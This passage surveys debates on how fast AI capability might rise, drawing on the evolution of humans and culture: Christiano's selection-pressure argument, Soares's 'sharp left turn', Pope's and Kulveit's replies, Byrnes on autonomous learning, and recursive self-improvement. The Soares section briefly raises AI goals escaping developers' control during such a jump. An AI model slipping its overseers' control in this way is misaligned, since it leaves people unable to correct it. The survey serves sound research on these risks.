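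Yudkowsky thinks genetic evidence supports a compact explanation of the jump from apes to humans, since natural selection had time to add only a limited number of genes after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, or roughly 19,000 years at 25 years per generation. Many mutations can spread at the same time, but six million years is still a short time for a major redesign.

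However, a small genetic change could also have produced a much larger brain without adding a new component. Neurons descend from cells that divide repeatedly early in development. Two more rounds of division, each doubling the number of cells, would quadruple the number of neurons. A few genes could prolong this stage, so we can't infer from the shortage of time which explanation is right.

In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Byrnes argues that AI is missing a fairly simple learning algorithm that the human cortex relies on. He says that nobody has discovered this algorithm yet and that large language models work differently. Once researchers find it, he expects them to need little further work and modest hardware to get from unimpressive systems to superhuman ones. As evidence, he cites people's ability to master fields such as rocketry, which evolution could not have prepared them for.

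But chimpanzees have a cortex too. If theirs uses the same basic algorithm as ours, the difference between us must come from something else, such as size or language. Byrnes's argument therefore depends mostly on his beliefs about brains and language models, and it could be right even if the ape-to-human comparison is useless.

AI Impacts examines a more general claim that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm, and finds it weak because people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare. The group would change its mind if it had strong reasons to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

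### The changing-selection-pressures argument

Christiano accepts that humans rose abruptly but denies that this tells us much about AI. His 2018 reply is now called the changing-selection-pressures argument, a name that Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument* credits to the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

Christiano argues that a chimpanzee's reproductive success depends on finding food and dealing with rivals, and hardly at all on designing technology or doing science. The two sets of abilities overlap, which is why evolution eventually produced humans, but the overlap is small. We should therefore not be surprised if simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at science, since natural selection had done little to favour those changes.

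Christiano then argues that selection can change direction quickly. As animals and their surroundings change, a skill that was almost worthless can become valuable. Selection for it then becomes strong, and the skill, which had been little developed, improves rapidly. Something similar can happen while developers train a single network, but he doesn't expect it in AI research as a whole, because developers want useful systems throughout.

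One could object that evolution always selected for fitness, and that humans have been extraordinarily successful by that standard. Christiano replies that natural selection doesn't favour a skill just because it will help an animal's distant descendants. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group. It was therefore not favouring anything close to world domination.

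He concludes that a process improves smoothly on the measure it selects for but can jump on other measures. Because AI developers select for usefulness, he expects usefulness to rise smoothly. AI Impacts points out that, on this view, someone who bred animals for human-like success could probably produce ones with chimpanzee-sized brains that were human-like but somewhat less capable. *Homo floresiensis*, a small relative of ours from the Indonesian island of Flores, offers some support, since it had a brain of only about 400 cubic centimetres and apparently made stone tools. But it descended from earlier members of the human family, and making stone tools takes far less ability than doing science.

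Christiano also argues that his explanation limits how much we can learn from the human case. Suppose we initially think there is a 20% chance that intelligence is inherently prone to jumps and, if it isn't, a 30% chance that a change in selection would produce a human-like jump anyway. The jump is then at most about 3.3 times (1/0.3) as likely if intelligence is prone to jumps as if it isn't, so seeing it raises the 20% to at most about 45%. The more plausible we found his explanation beforehand, the less the human case should change our minds.

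A similar argument compares humans with each other. The mathematician John von Neumann had a roughly ordinary-sized brain but was vastly better than most people at mathematics and physics. Christiano thinks his reply to the ape-to-human argument applies here too, but somewhat less strongly, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

### Does the landscape have cliffs?

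Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the argument in detail. Yudkowsky agrees that the curve should look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability, but he thinks chimpanzees can't build a nuclear power station because their intelligence isn't general enough. Building one requires nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and evolution never prepared any animal for all of these. It selected our ancestors for tasks such as making handaxes and outwitting each other, but the resulting brains could also learn physics. Yudkowsky infers that a small change in design can bring competence in many fields at once.

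He also denies that an AI with most of the required technology must have a similar share of the impact. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10% of the effect on the world. He accuses Christiano of showing only that AI might follow a different curve and then assuming the curve will be smooth.

That criticism is fair, since a difference between evolution and AI research doesn't by itself show that AI will progress smoothly. But the chimpanzee example doesn't by itself show that AI will progress suddenly, either. Evolution did not select animals for being 10% as good as humans at engineering, so the absence of such animals doesn't show that they were impossible.

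*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* defends the case for jumps by treating ability as height in a landscape of possible designs. Natural selection moves through this landscape in small steps, with little foresight. If ability rose very quickly along the path evolution took, the landscape must contain some steep slopes, whatever selection favoured at the time. A search aimed directly at intelligence might be even more likely to find them, because it looks for the steepest way up.

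One reader answered that selection may not have favoured general intelligence for most of evolutionary history, and then began to. The rise could then have been continuous but fast on an evolutionary timescale. About 240,000 generations have passed since the split from chimpanzees, so even a very large total change could have come from tiny steps. The human case is good evidence that intelligence can rise quickly, but weak evidence that it can jump discontinuously.

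### Would developers miss it too?

Ngo thinks Christiano's argument requires that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for cultural ability all along, and that AI developers will continually pursue whatever makes their systems more capable. He gave these claims probabilities of 50% and 30% respectively, which would imply a 15% chance that both were true if they were independent. But he became only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff, because he considered this reasoning highly speculative.

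His doubts about the first claim concern why chimpanzees lack human-like culture. He gave a 45% chance to the explanation most favourable to Christiano, that selection on individuals failed to favour skills that would have helped the group. He gave 40% to such skills not being very useful until other abilities are in place, and 15% to their being too complex to evolve without those abilities. If either of the last two explanations is right, AI might also improve abruptly once it had the necessary foundations, even if developers had aimed for usefulness from the start.

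Ngo doubts the second claim because researchers can overlook powerful ideas for years. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks, much of the field dismissed the approach, which now dominates AI. Such an oversight could matter more as computing power grows. Suppose a method is useless on small computers but extremely effective on large ones. If researchers discover it early, its benefits grow gradually as hardware improves, but if they discover it late, they get most of the benefits at once.

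Developers might also aim at the wrong thing. They understand little of what happens inside a neural network, and they may train it on tasks that are easy to score in the hope that the resulting skills will carry over to other tasks. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* notes that researchers have mostly worked towards narrow substitutes for intelligence. A system could then gain an important ability as a side effect of being optimised for something else, as humans did.

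Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that Ngo should have compared what evolution and developers select for, rather than how well they search. Shah would expect smooth progress as long as developers kept selecting systems for their usefulness, even if they were no better at searching than evolution. He gave the example of a student who studies physics for years and then learns abstract algebra to understand relativity. The physics training makes the algebra easy, so a graph of algebra skill would show a sudden jump, while a graph of physics skill would not. It would be odd to say the student had been overlooking algebra.

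Ngo answered that culture eventually increased fitness greatly, so one could equally say that evolution was selecting for fitness badly. Shah accepted that this wasn't wrong but thought it was useless for predictions, because humans plan for the long term far better than evolution does. He also asked whether a monkey with a mutation for slightly better cultural learning would have more children. If it wouldn't, natural selection had not missed an opportunity to increase fitness.

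Shah and Ngo considered what would happen if someone bred monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected a much smoother rise than in the human case, at least if the breeder could reward early signs of intelligence or culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a jump similar to the human one. The experiment would take far too long to run.

Shah is right that the target matters, but choosing the right target doesn't guarantee small steps. If a developer always keeps the most useful system, usefulness never falls, but it can still leap when someone finds a much better design. Shah suggested that a deeper understanding of a subject can produce discontinuities, and gave nuclear weapons as an example. A smooth path for AI therefore depends on whether useful intermediate designs exist and developers find them before the much better ones.

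### The market for AI below human level

Christiano's argument implies that AI should become valuable well before it reaches human level. This prediction is easier to test than most claims about takeoff. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown from almost nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. He said it rose by several billion more in January 2026.

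AI use also spread quickly. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in autumn 2023 to about 10% two years later.

The systems behind these figures could not do most jobs from start to finish, yet people paid for them to write code, draft documents and answer questions. No employer could hire a chimpanzee to do even a tenth of a programmer's work. The record supports Christiano on the run-up to human-level AI, because developers who aimed for usefulness did find valuable systems along the way.

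Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because customers may get more value than they pay for, or may be experimenting with products that will disappoint them. These sales are also far short of the four-year doubling of world output in Christiano's test, since ten billion dollars is less than 0.01% of annual world output.

The pace of growth could even count against Christiano. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025. If the output of AI as a whole kept growing at that rate until it rivalled human output, the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test, despite the steady trend. One company's early growth is a poor guide to the whole industry, but a smooth and profitable run-up doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

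The record is also compatible with a missing component. In the 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as having a broad but shallow kind of generality. He thought gradient descent could learn shallow patterns from far more data than any animal encounters, and so reach some fields by a different route than evolution took. Systems of this kind can earn billions of dollars whether or not a deeper form of generality remains to be found. If someone finds it, the existing market might make the jump larger, because the customers and data centres would already exist.

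## Culture and the passing on of what is learned

Cumulative culture, the knowledge that people pass on and add to over generations, is the most likely source of the power humans have gained since their brains stopped growing. If culture caused these gains, forecasters need to know whether AI has yet to develop something similar. An AI system that loses most of what it learns could improve very quickly once it could retain that knowledge.

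### How knowledge builds up

In parts of West Africa, chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. The young take years to learn how, by watching their mothers and practising. The skill is cultural, since it outlives any one animal without being encoded in the genes, but improvements to it hardly accumulate. Archaeologists have found chimpanzee nut-cracking stones about 4,300 years old in Ivory Coast, and chimpanzees there still use much the same technique.

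Nobody could invent a sailing ship from nothing in one lifetime, but a shipbuilder can learn the craft from others and then improve the rudder. Psychologists call this the ratchet effect, which Sahin describes as a group keeping its skills while adding new ones.

A simple model shows why accurate copying matters so much. Suppose each generation learns a fraction f of what the previous generation knew, and also makes discoveries equal to a fraction g of that earlier knowledge. Then

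knowledge of the next generation = (f + g) × knowledge of this generation

If g is 0.1 and f is 0.85, knowledge shrinks by 5% every generation and eventually disappears. If better copying raises f to 0.95, knowledge grows by 5% every generation and doubles about every 14 generations.

The growth rate rises smoothly through this threshold, so crossing it doesn't by itself cause a jump, although it completely changes the long-run outcome. If f + g is 1.01, knowledge takes about 70 generations to double, or some 1,700 years.

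### A threshold in simulated brains

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, simulated how brains and culture might have evolved together. They assumed that a larger brain needs more food and makes birth harder, but can hold more useful knowledge, which helps an animal survive or have more young. A large brain is therefore a disadvantage if it holds too little knowledge to make up for these burdens.

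The simulation starts with 50 groups of 10 individuals, all with small brains and no knowledge. Each individual learns either by itself, through trial and error, or from its parent. It may then have a second period of learning, when it can copy the more successful adults in its group. Individuals also move between groups, and a group with more knowledge can support more members. Brain size, the tendency to copy and the tendency to copy adults other than the parent all evolve.

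Under a narrow range of conditions, a feedback loop develops in which accumulated knowledge favours brains that are better at copying and storing it, and these brains allow more knowledge to accumulate. One condition is high transmission fidelity, which is roughly the share of a teacher's knowledge that a learner acquires. If the population begins as social learners, fidelity has to be above 0.85. If it begins as individuals who learn only on their own, which Muthukrishna and colleagues consider more realistic, fidelity has to be nearly 1.

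Copying is useful only if somebody nearby knows something worth copying, so the first social learners have little to gain, however good they are at it. A lineage that comes to depend on culture also has to keep copying accurately, because if it loses access to knowledge, selection will favour smaller brains again.

*Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) found a similar feedback loop in its own simulations. The loop was more likely to start when some learned behaviours benefited the individual and others benefited the group.

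These models show that gradual changes in brains can set off a rapid rise in knowledge, but they provide much less support for any particular threshold. The figure of 0.85 applies to simulated knowledge that varies only in amount, and nobody has measured its equivalent in early humans. Muthukrishna and colleagues compared other predictions, such as the relation between brain size and group size, with data on living species. But a human-like runaway has happened only once, so that part of the model can't be tested against other cases.

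### The overhang argument

An overhang is a stock of a resource that builds up before anyone can make full use of it. *Is there a culture overhang* applies this idea to AI. The first humans who were good at learning from others had few others to learn from, and their descendants spent thousands of generations accumulating knowledge. An AI that became equally good at learning would already have that knowledge available to it.

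The essay uses GPT-3 as an example of a system that had access to a vast amount of writing but did little with it. If GPT-3 processed a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about biases in human thinking, it wouldn't start checking its own thinking for them. The essay suggests that small differences in the ability to learn compound, and that past some threshold a model might suddenly be able to tell good ideas from bad ones and pick out the best of everything people have written.

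Education makes this somewhat plausible. Students can learn in a few years mathematics that took over two thousand years to develop, because they don't repeat the failed attempts. An AI could read much faster than a student and combine fields that no single person has time to master.

The parallel with early humans is weak in one respect. Our ancestors lacked both the ability to learn much from others and a large stock of knowledge, and each was of little use without the other. Language models have had the stock from the beginning. Developers have trained every generation to predict human writing, so training has always rewarded using that knowledge. Models' ability to use it has improved in many steps since GPT-3, which we would not expect if all the benefit arrived at a single threshold. The argument could still hold for a narrower skill, such as judging whether a new idea is sound, if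 models need that skill to go beyond what people have written.

### Soares's sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the best-known forecast of a sudden rise of this kind. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that some team's AI will begin to perform very well far outside the situations covered by its training. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn". His main concern is that the methods developers use to control the system's goals would fail at the same time, but his forecast about ability doesn't depend on that.

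Soares argues that a search that rewards much simpler tasks can produce very general ability, since humans reached the Moon even though natural selection never favored them for rocket engineering. He also uses the human case to answer people who expect rival AI systems to stay close together. He says that in the one real example we have, the arrival of humans put a sharp kink in the trends for measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo weight.

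Soares's case for expecting such a turn doesn't rest on human history alone. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, much as counting apples and counting sheep both teach arithmetic. A system under enough pressure to perform should therefore develop general reasoning skills, whatever tasks it started with. Soares thinks this is how natural selection produced general intelligence without foresight. His argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, since humans far surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

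Soares mentions the objection that humans owe their advantage to the invention of culture, and that an AI built within our culture could not gain the same advantage over us. He doesn't argue against it, but his own measures show why it deserves an answer. For more than 99.9% of our species' history, until the first crewed balloon flights in 1783, birds could fly and humans couldn't. General intelligence may have been necessary for aircraft, but knowledge had to accumulate first.

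### Pope's reply

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope accepts that humans made a sharp left turn but argues that this provides no evidence about AI. He begins with how much animals learn and then lose.

In most species, an animal's learning dies with it. Human culture changed this by letting part of each generation's learning reach the next one.

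Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, which is about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes one step. He estimates that if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

On this account, our ancestors' brains improved smoothly. Learning within a lifetime had always been far faster than selection, but its results were lost when individuals died, so better brains made little lasting difference. Once culture began to preserve those results, progress sped up enormously without any sudden improvement in individual brains.

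Pope then argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. To imitate evolution, they would have to train a vast number of learners from scratch for billions of steps each, delete each one, and use its results only to make one small change to the design of the next. In practice they put most of their computation into training one large model, whose weights keep what it learns.

OpenAI, for example, adjusted its methods for GPT-4 using much smaller models, and could predict some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the computation. Pope doubts that adjusting the design took as much computation in total as the final training run. Researchers have also tried training methods with two nested loops. One well-known method spent 10 to 40 times as much computation on its inner loop as on its outer loop, but later researchers achieved about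 the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's computation.

Developers discard something when they train each new model from scratch, but Pope argues that this matters little because each leading model uses much more computation than the one before. If each model uses ten times as much as the last, all the earlier runs together used only about a ninth as much as the newest. If each uses twice as much, the earlier runs together used about as much as the newest, so recovering all of it could at most double the total. Culture, by contrast, gave humans access to a reserve that Pope measures in the billions.

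His figure of 100,000 is much less certain than the contrast itself. It compares numbers of steps rather than amounts of knowledge. Many of a brain's updates repeat what every other brain learns, such as how to walk. One step of selection, however, acts on a whole population and can add many bits of information to its genes. The share of learning that culture preserves is also a guess. If that share were one part in a billion, culture would advance about as fast as selection. The true share may have been tiny during much of the Stone Age, when some ways of making tools hardly changed for tens of thousands of years.

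### Two fast routes that remain open

Pope describes two feedback loops that could make takeoff fast, neither of which depends on a reserve like the one in human evolution.

AI systems could contribute to AI research, and progress could speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. Or they could seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. For instance, to improve at bioengineering, an AI might run and analyse experiments in rapid cycles and learn much faster than human scientists.

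He expects either route to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also expects narrower gains. He thinks humans became so versatile because science kept widening the range of things they could learn about. An AI that gathers data on proteins should get better at bioengineering, but that is no reason to expect it to become good at everything else.

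Soares could answer that learning about one field often teaches general reasoning skills. A physics student, for example, also learns to build models and check them against evidence. Developers can test how far such skills carry over in trained models, but the history of human culture does little to settle the question.

### Was the human reserve really there?

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit calls Pope's version of evolutionary history somewhere between speculative and wrong, because animals have many ways to pass on information outside their genes. Parents teach their young or let the young imitate them. Mothers influence their offspring through hormones and conditions in the womb, and pass on useful microbes. Beavers leave behind dams that shape the lives of later generations.

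Kulveit argues that if so many lineages have found ways around the genetic bottleneck, evolution is unlikely to have left an enormous benefit from doing so unexploited. He adds that about 10% of the neurons in certain regions of the monkey cortex are mirror neurons, which respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. He takes this as a sign that monkeys already have a high-capacity channel for learning by imitation.

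Mirror neurons are weak evidence for Kulveit's view, because neuroscientists disagree about what these cells do, and monkeys, which have them, are poor imitators. One reader objected that none of the channels on Kulveit's list can carry general knowledge about the world without symbolic language. A beaver, for example, can inherit a dam but not an explanation of how rivers behave. Kulveit replied that this supports his case, since symbolic language is the sort of invention that could appear abruptly and make many other things possible.

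His own preferred account treats culture as a second evolutionary search, running on many brains at once. Ideas and practices spread from person to person, and began to evolve in their own right once each produced, on average, more than one copy. This search was faster than genetic evolution and led to the use of fire, versatile communication and the division of labour. The ability to pass on information may have grown afterwards, because there was more worth passing on.

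To show how this differs from Pope's account, he imagines a world in which any animal that repeats a particular string of 128 bits gains a 50% advantage in fitness. Animals there might easily have been able to transmit 128 bits for millions of years without coming across the right string. Once one did, their rise would be sudden. If human culture began with a discovery of this kind, AI systems might also be one discovery away from a sudden gain, however efficiently developers preserve what models learn.

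Kulveit doesn't claim that this is what happened. He thinks most of the evidence is gone, because human genes have since evolved for around ten thousand generations in environments shaped by culture. Children today are very good at learning from adults, but that ability may be a result of culture rather than its cause. Similarly, chihuahuas are much tamer than wolves, but that isn't a reason to think dogs arose because their wild ancestors had some latent tameness.

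The timing of human progress adds to the uncertainty. In the discussion of Kulveit's essay, one reader claimed that Neanderthal stone tools did not advance at all over 500,000 years, while the technology of *Homo sapiens* kept accelerating. That would suggest an early and decisive difference in the capacity for culture. The claim is too strong, since Neanderthals developed new ways of working stone and made glue from birch bark. Another reader placed the turning point at the beginning of farming, arguing that *Homo sapiens* had only a moderate advantage over other humans until then and that farming arose independently in about six places.

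A lucky discovery in one group can't easily explain why farming began independently in several places. These separate origins suggest that many groups had reached a similar level of knowledge, or that something changed for all of them, such as the warmer and more stable climate after the last ice age. Either way, Pope's mechanism may explain why culture could eventually outpace genetic evolution, but it doesn't explain why this took so long after modern brains evolved, or what set it off.

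### Does one explained case empty the analogy?

Pope argues that if we understand why humans rose so quickly, and know that the same cause doesn't operate in AI, we should stop using evolution to forecast the speed of AI development. He compares evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns who fit landmines in place of hubcaps. Their cars explode, but that gives other carmakers no reason to worry that their own cars will.

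Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, rejects this standard in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He points out that every historical comparison involves some mechanism that differs from the present case. If that were enough to dismiss a comparison, we would have to dismiss nearly all of them. He says that if the clowns had become the world's leading carmaker, we could learn something even from them.

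He also imagines a past in which human abilities rose slowly and steadily and civilisation took millions of years to reach its present state. People would surely have taken that as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI. If a slow rise would have lowered our estimate of the chance of a jump, the fast rise that happened must raise it at least a little.

This last point is correct unless we are certain that Pope's mechanism would have produced a jump anyway. As with Christiano's explanation, how much the human jump changes our views depends on how much we trust Pope's. Suppose we again start with a 20% chance that intelligence is prone to jumps, which would have made a human jump certain. If intelligence isn't prone to jumps, suppose a human jump was still certain if Pope is right about culture, but had only a 10% chance if he is wrong. Seeing the human jump then raises the 20% to about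 23% if we have 80% confidence in Pope's explanation, and to about 40% if we have 30% confidence.

Kulveit's doubts about what happened to our ancestors therefore strengthen Mowshowitz's objection. They also make it harder to say what we should look for in AI.

Mowshowitz also objects that Pope's two fast routes closely resemble culture. He compares AI systems that improve AI research to people working out how to educate others, and AI systems that seek out training data to parents and teachers who prepare material for children. He sees no reason to require a billionfold difference between an inner and an outer loop before calling the result a sharp left turn. If many copies of an AI could do research at human level but much faster, he thinks progress might speed up by orders of magnitude. He would consider a takeoff lasting a few years sharp enough.

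The two writers are partly using the term differently. Pope denies that the particular cause of the human jump will recur, while Mowshowitz cares whether a jump of similar size will happen for any reason. Both could be right, in which case a forecast of fast takeoff would have to rest on evidence about how AI research works, and the human example would mainly show that such an acceleration is possible.

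### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor guide to AI training, but he thinks Pope leaves out most of what makes culture powerful. He divides the growth of knowledge into three parts. People generate ideas and pass them on, they select the ones that seem true or useful, and they keep building on those. He says Pope's argument deals only with the first part. Language models can absorb human ideas very quickly, but that doesn't show that they can judge new ideas and build on them indefinitely.

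Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new information. He calls this autonomous learning. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, could do it too, because the rules of chess always determined which side had won. Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof, let AI systems learn mathematics in a similar way.

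But human mathematicians developed their subject long before proof assistants existed. They relied on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know. Discernment improves with practice, and it works in fields such as law, economics and military strategy, where no program can check the answer.

According to Byrnes, Pope thinks a system can learn autonomously if it is better at recognising good work than at producing it. It can then produce many attempts, score them and train on the best. How much it improves depends on how accurately it scores them. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem, of which five are right, two contain errors that the scorer always misses, and 93 contain errors that it detects. The model then trains on seven attempts, five of them right, so its accuracy could rise from 5% to about 71%. Repeating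 the process wouldn't raise it further, because the scorer can't tell the remaining errors from correct work. To keep improving, the system has to get better at judging work as well as producing it.

Byrnes also rejects the idea that the supply of new experimental data will limit how far an AI can go. Some scientists make much more progress than others from the same number of measurements, because they have better ideas about what to measure and what the results mean. Many answers may already be in published papers that nobody has analysed well. If he is right, Pope's second route could be faster and broader than Pope expects, since better judgement in one field may help in others.

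In January 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available models did not have all three parts to any significant degree. A scientist who notices a mistake can permanently drop the false belief, and the next edition of a textbook can leave it out for everyone. A model could correct a mistake within its context window, but the correction was lost when the conversation ended. Training did produce lasting changes, but it depended partly on human knowledge or on problems with known answers.

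He expects someone to develop a method that supplies the missing parts in every field at once, as happened in humans. He would bet against this happening in a single training run, and thinks the transition might take a couple of years. His argument is easier to test than most comparisons with evolution, because one can look for a system that keeps improving in fields without an automatic check, for as long as it runs, with no new material from people.

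But humans are an imperfect example of his third stage. A scientific community selects ideas through experiments, criticism and competition among many people, and it still keeps some false ones for generations. If AI systems also need such institutions, they may gradually become able to build on their own work as developers learn how to organise it.

### Possible new channels for AI models

Pope's claim that AI training keeps what it learns is true of a single training run, but less true of what models learn while people use them, which they lose when the conversation ends. Kulveit considers this loss obviously inefficient. Millions of people explain things to models every day, so the lost lessons might form a reserve of the kind Pope says AI lacks.

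A rough calculation suggests that this reserve is substantial but much smaller than the one Pope attributes to evolution. Suppose people have a billion conversations a day with AI models, each 1,000 tokens long. That makes a trillion tokens a day. In 15 days the total would equal the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, and in a year it would be about 24 times that number. Much of this text would be repetitive, and developers already train on some conversations. Systems that work alone for hours would add to the total. Even so, the factor is in the tens, compared with over a billion in Pope's account of human evolution.

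A new channel would have to carry useful lessons from one model's work to other copies or later models, in a form they could build on. One possibility is a shared memory, such as a collection of notes that thousands of copies can read and edit. This could spread errors as well as discoveries within minutes, so the copies would need a way to identify reliable notes.

Models could in principle exchange information more directly than through written notes. Kulveit says that to transfer a model's unspoken knowledge to a different model today, a developer has the first model write a huge number of examples in human language and trains the second on them. The second model then has to rebuild an internal version of what the first had learned. He mentions a report by the researcher Eric Drexler based on the idea that AI systems could communicate far more efficiently in a format closer to their own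 internal workings. If developers made such a format work between different models, communication between them could improve abruptly, a change comparable in some ways to the appearance of language.

Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and developers already use it widely. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparison of distillation and training through rewards. It had trained a large model, R1, to reason through problems by rewarding it for correct answers. It then used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and trained several smaller models on them. One of these, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size by rewarding it for correct answers, that model solved only 47%.

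The smaller model therefore gained much more by learning from R1 than by practising on its own. In terms of the cultural brain models, it had a skilled teacher and a high-fidelity channel. But it did not overtake R1, and DeepSeek concluded that further progress would still require stronger starting models and more training with rewards. The experiment shows that AI systems can pass on a skill with relatively little computation, which helps competitors catch up with a leader. It provides little evidence that repeated copying alone would speed up the leader's progress.

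Training on AI-written work could help more if each generation added something new and someone removed the mistakes. Models can get worse when each one trains only on unfiltered text from its predecessor, because errors build up over the generations and unusual material disappears. Programs and formal proofs are the most promising cases because a computer can check them, so developers can keep the work that passes and train the next model on it. To filter essays or business plans, developers need human reviewers or another model's judgement.

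*Machine culture*, an article by researchers in psychology, anthropology and AI, describes chatbots as a new way of transmitting human culture and argues that machines are also changing how culture varies and how people select from it. This makes AI culture less likely to separate sharply from human culture. People publish work they wrote with AI, later models train on it, and users build on what those models produce. This loop can speed up gradually as AI does more of the work, but publication and retraining limit its pace. A sudden change would be more likely if developers achieved continual learning, which would let models update their weights from each day's work.

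## Feedback when AI improves AI research

Work that people write with AI can become training data for later models. AI can also improve its successors more directly, by doing some of the research that produces them. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that runaway progress, which he called an "intelligence explosion", would "unquestionably" follow.

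Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument requires each machine to design a better one. Good's definition guarantees only that the first machine is a better designer than any human, and leaves open how large each further improvement is and how long it takes. If one machine gains 50 points on some scale of ability, the next gains 25, the one after that 12.5, and so on, the improvements can continue forever without the total gain reaching 100. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reject the word "unquestionably" for this reason. They say an explosion may not follow if good ideas become harder to find, or if the research runs short of something that better AI can't supply.

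### Evolution's own feedback

Evolution has a similar feedback loop, because populations differ in their capacity to produce useful inherited variation, which biologists call evolvability. A change that raises evolvability speeds up later adaptation. Sex is one such change, since it greatly increased the information gained per generation in MacKay's model.

Mutation rates can evolve too, because some genes control how accurately cells copy and repair their DNA. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, and several of them evolved mutation rates roughly 100 times the original. A fault in a repair gene caused more mutations, a few of which were useful. The bacteria reproduced without sex, so the fault spread along with the useful mutations it had caused. As the bacteria became better adapted, useful mutations became rarer while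 harmful ones kept appearing, and at least one population evolved back towards a lower rate.

Bodies also evolve more easily if they are modular, meaning that one part can change without disrupting the rest. If every mutation changed the whole body, almost all mutations would do harm. A bat's wing is a hand with very long fingers, and those fingers could lengthen without the toes doing the same because partly separate genetic switches control growth in the front and hind limbs.

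Erden (2025) argues in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* that today's neural networks lack a modular structure. What a network knows is spread across its weights, so engineers can't easily replace a faulty part. An AI system that helps build its successor can still work on the code, the training data and the training method, which engineers can change separately.

Evolution's feedback is weak because nothing directs it. Any long-run gain in evolvability from sex, a repair gene or a body plan is only a by-product. These gains also show little sign of building on one another as Good imagined. For example, sex doesn't seem to have helped evolution find a better mechanism.

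In our own ancestry, generations have become longer. A bacterium can divide within half an hour and a mouse can breed at about two months old, but a human generation takes about 25 years. But AI researchers can study their own methods and change them on purpose, and an AI that did their work could do the same. We can therefore learn little from genetic evolution about how strong the feedback loop in AI research might be.

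### Genes, culture and cooperation in AI

Genes are only one of the ways in which humans became more capable. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, match three processes in human evolution to three kinds of recursive self-improvement. (ASI, artificial superintelligence, means AI that is more capable than large organisations of people.)

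| Kind | Human counterpart | What improves in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Changes in DNA | Code, network designs, learning algorithms and chips |
| Memetic | Culture | Reusable results, such as tools, proofs, notes and training data |
| Cooperative | Division of labour | How a group of AI systems shares out work and resources |

Genetic self-improvement raises what a system could achieve with ideal data and enough computing power. Genewein and colleagues think it could matter much more for AI than it has for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared, because AI systems can change their own code quickly and in fine detail.

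Memetic self-improvement can work without any change in design. AlphaZero's network suggested moves, a search through possible continuations found better ones, and training on these better moves improved the network's suggestions. The program reached superhuman chess by repeating this cycle with the same basic design.

Cooperative self-improvement depends on specialists. Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food, even with every relevant book available. Specialisation frees resources that a group can use to support more members and further specialisation. Groups of AI systems currently gain more from working in parallel than from specialising, since their members are often the same general model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether cooperation will play a major part in AI self-improvement.

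We can't use the comparison to apply speeds from human history to AI, because AI developers can test many designs in a year, whereas genes change only once per generation. But it shows that AI can take part in feedback loops of very different lengths. An existing model can use a new tool or note immediately, while a new network design can only be used after a training run.

Each kind of loop also needs a way to recognise improvements. Genewein and colleagues consider this difficulty one of the most plausible practical obstacles, because nobody has a fast and reliable test of general ability beyond the human level. A loop with a poor test could stall or make systems worse. Natural selection needs no separate test, because reproducing more is the measure of success.

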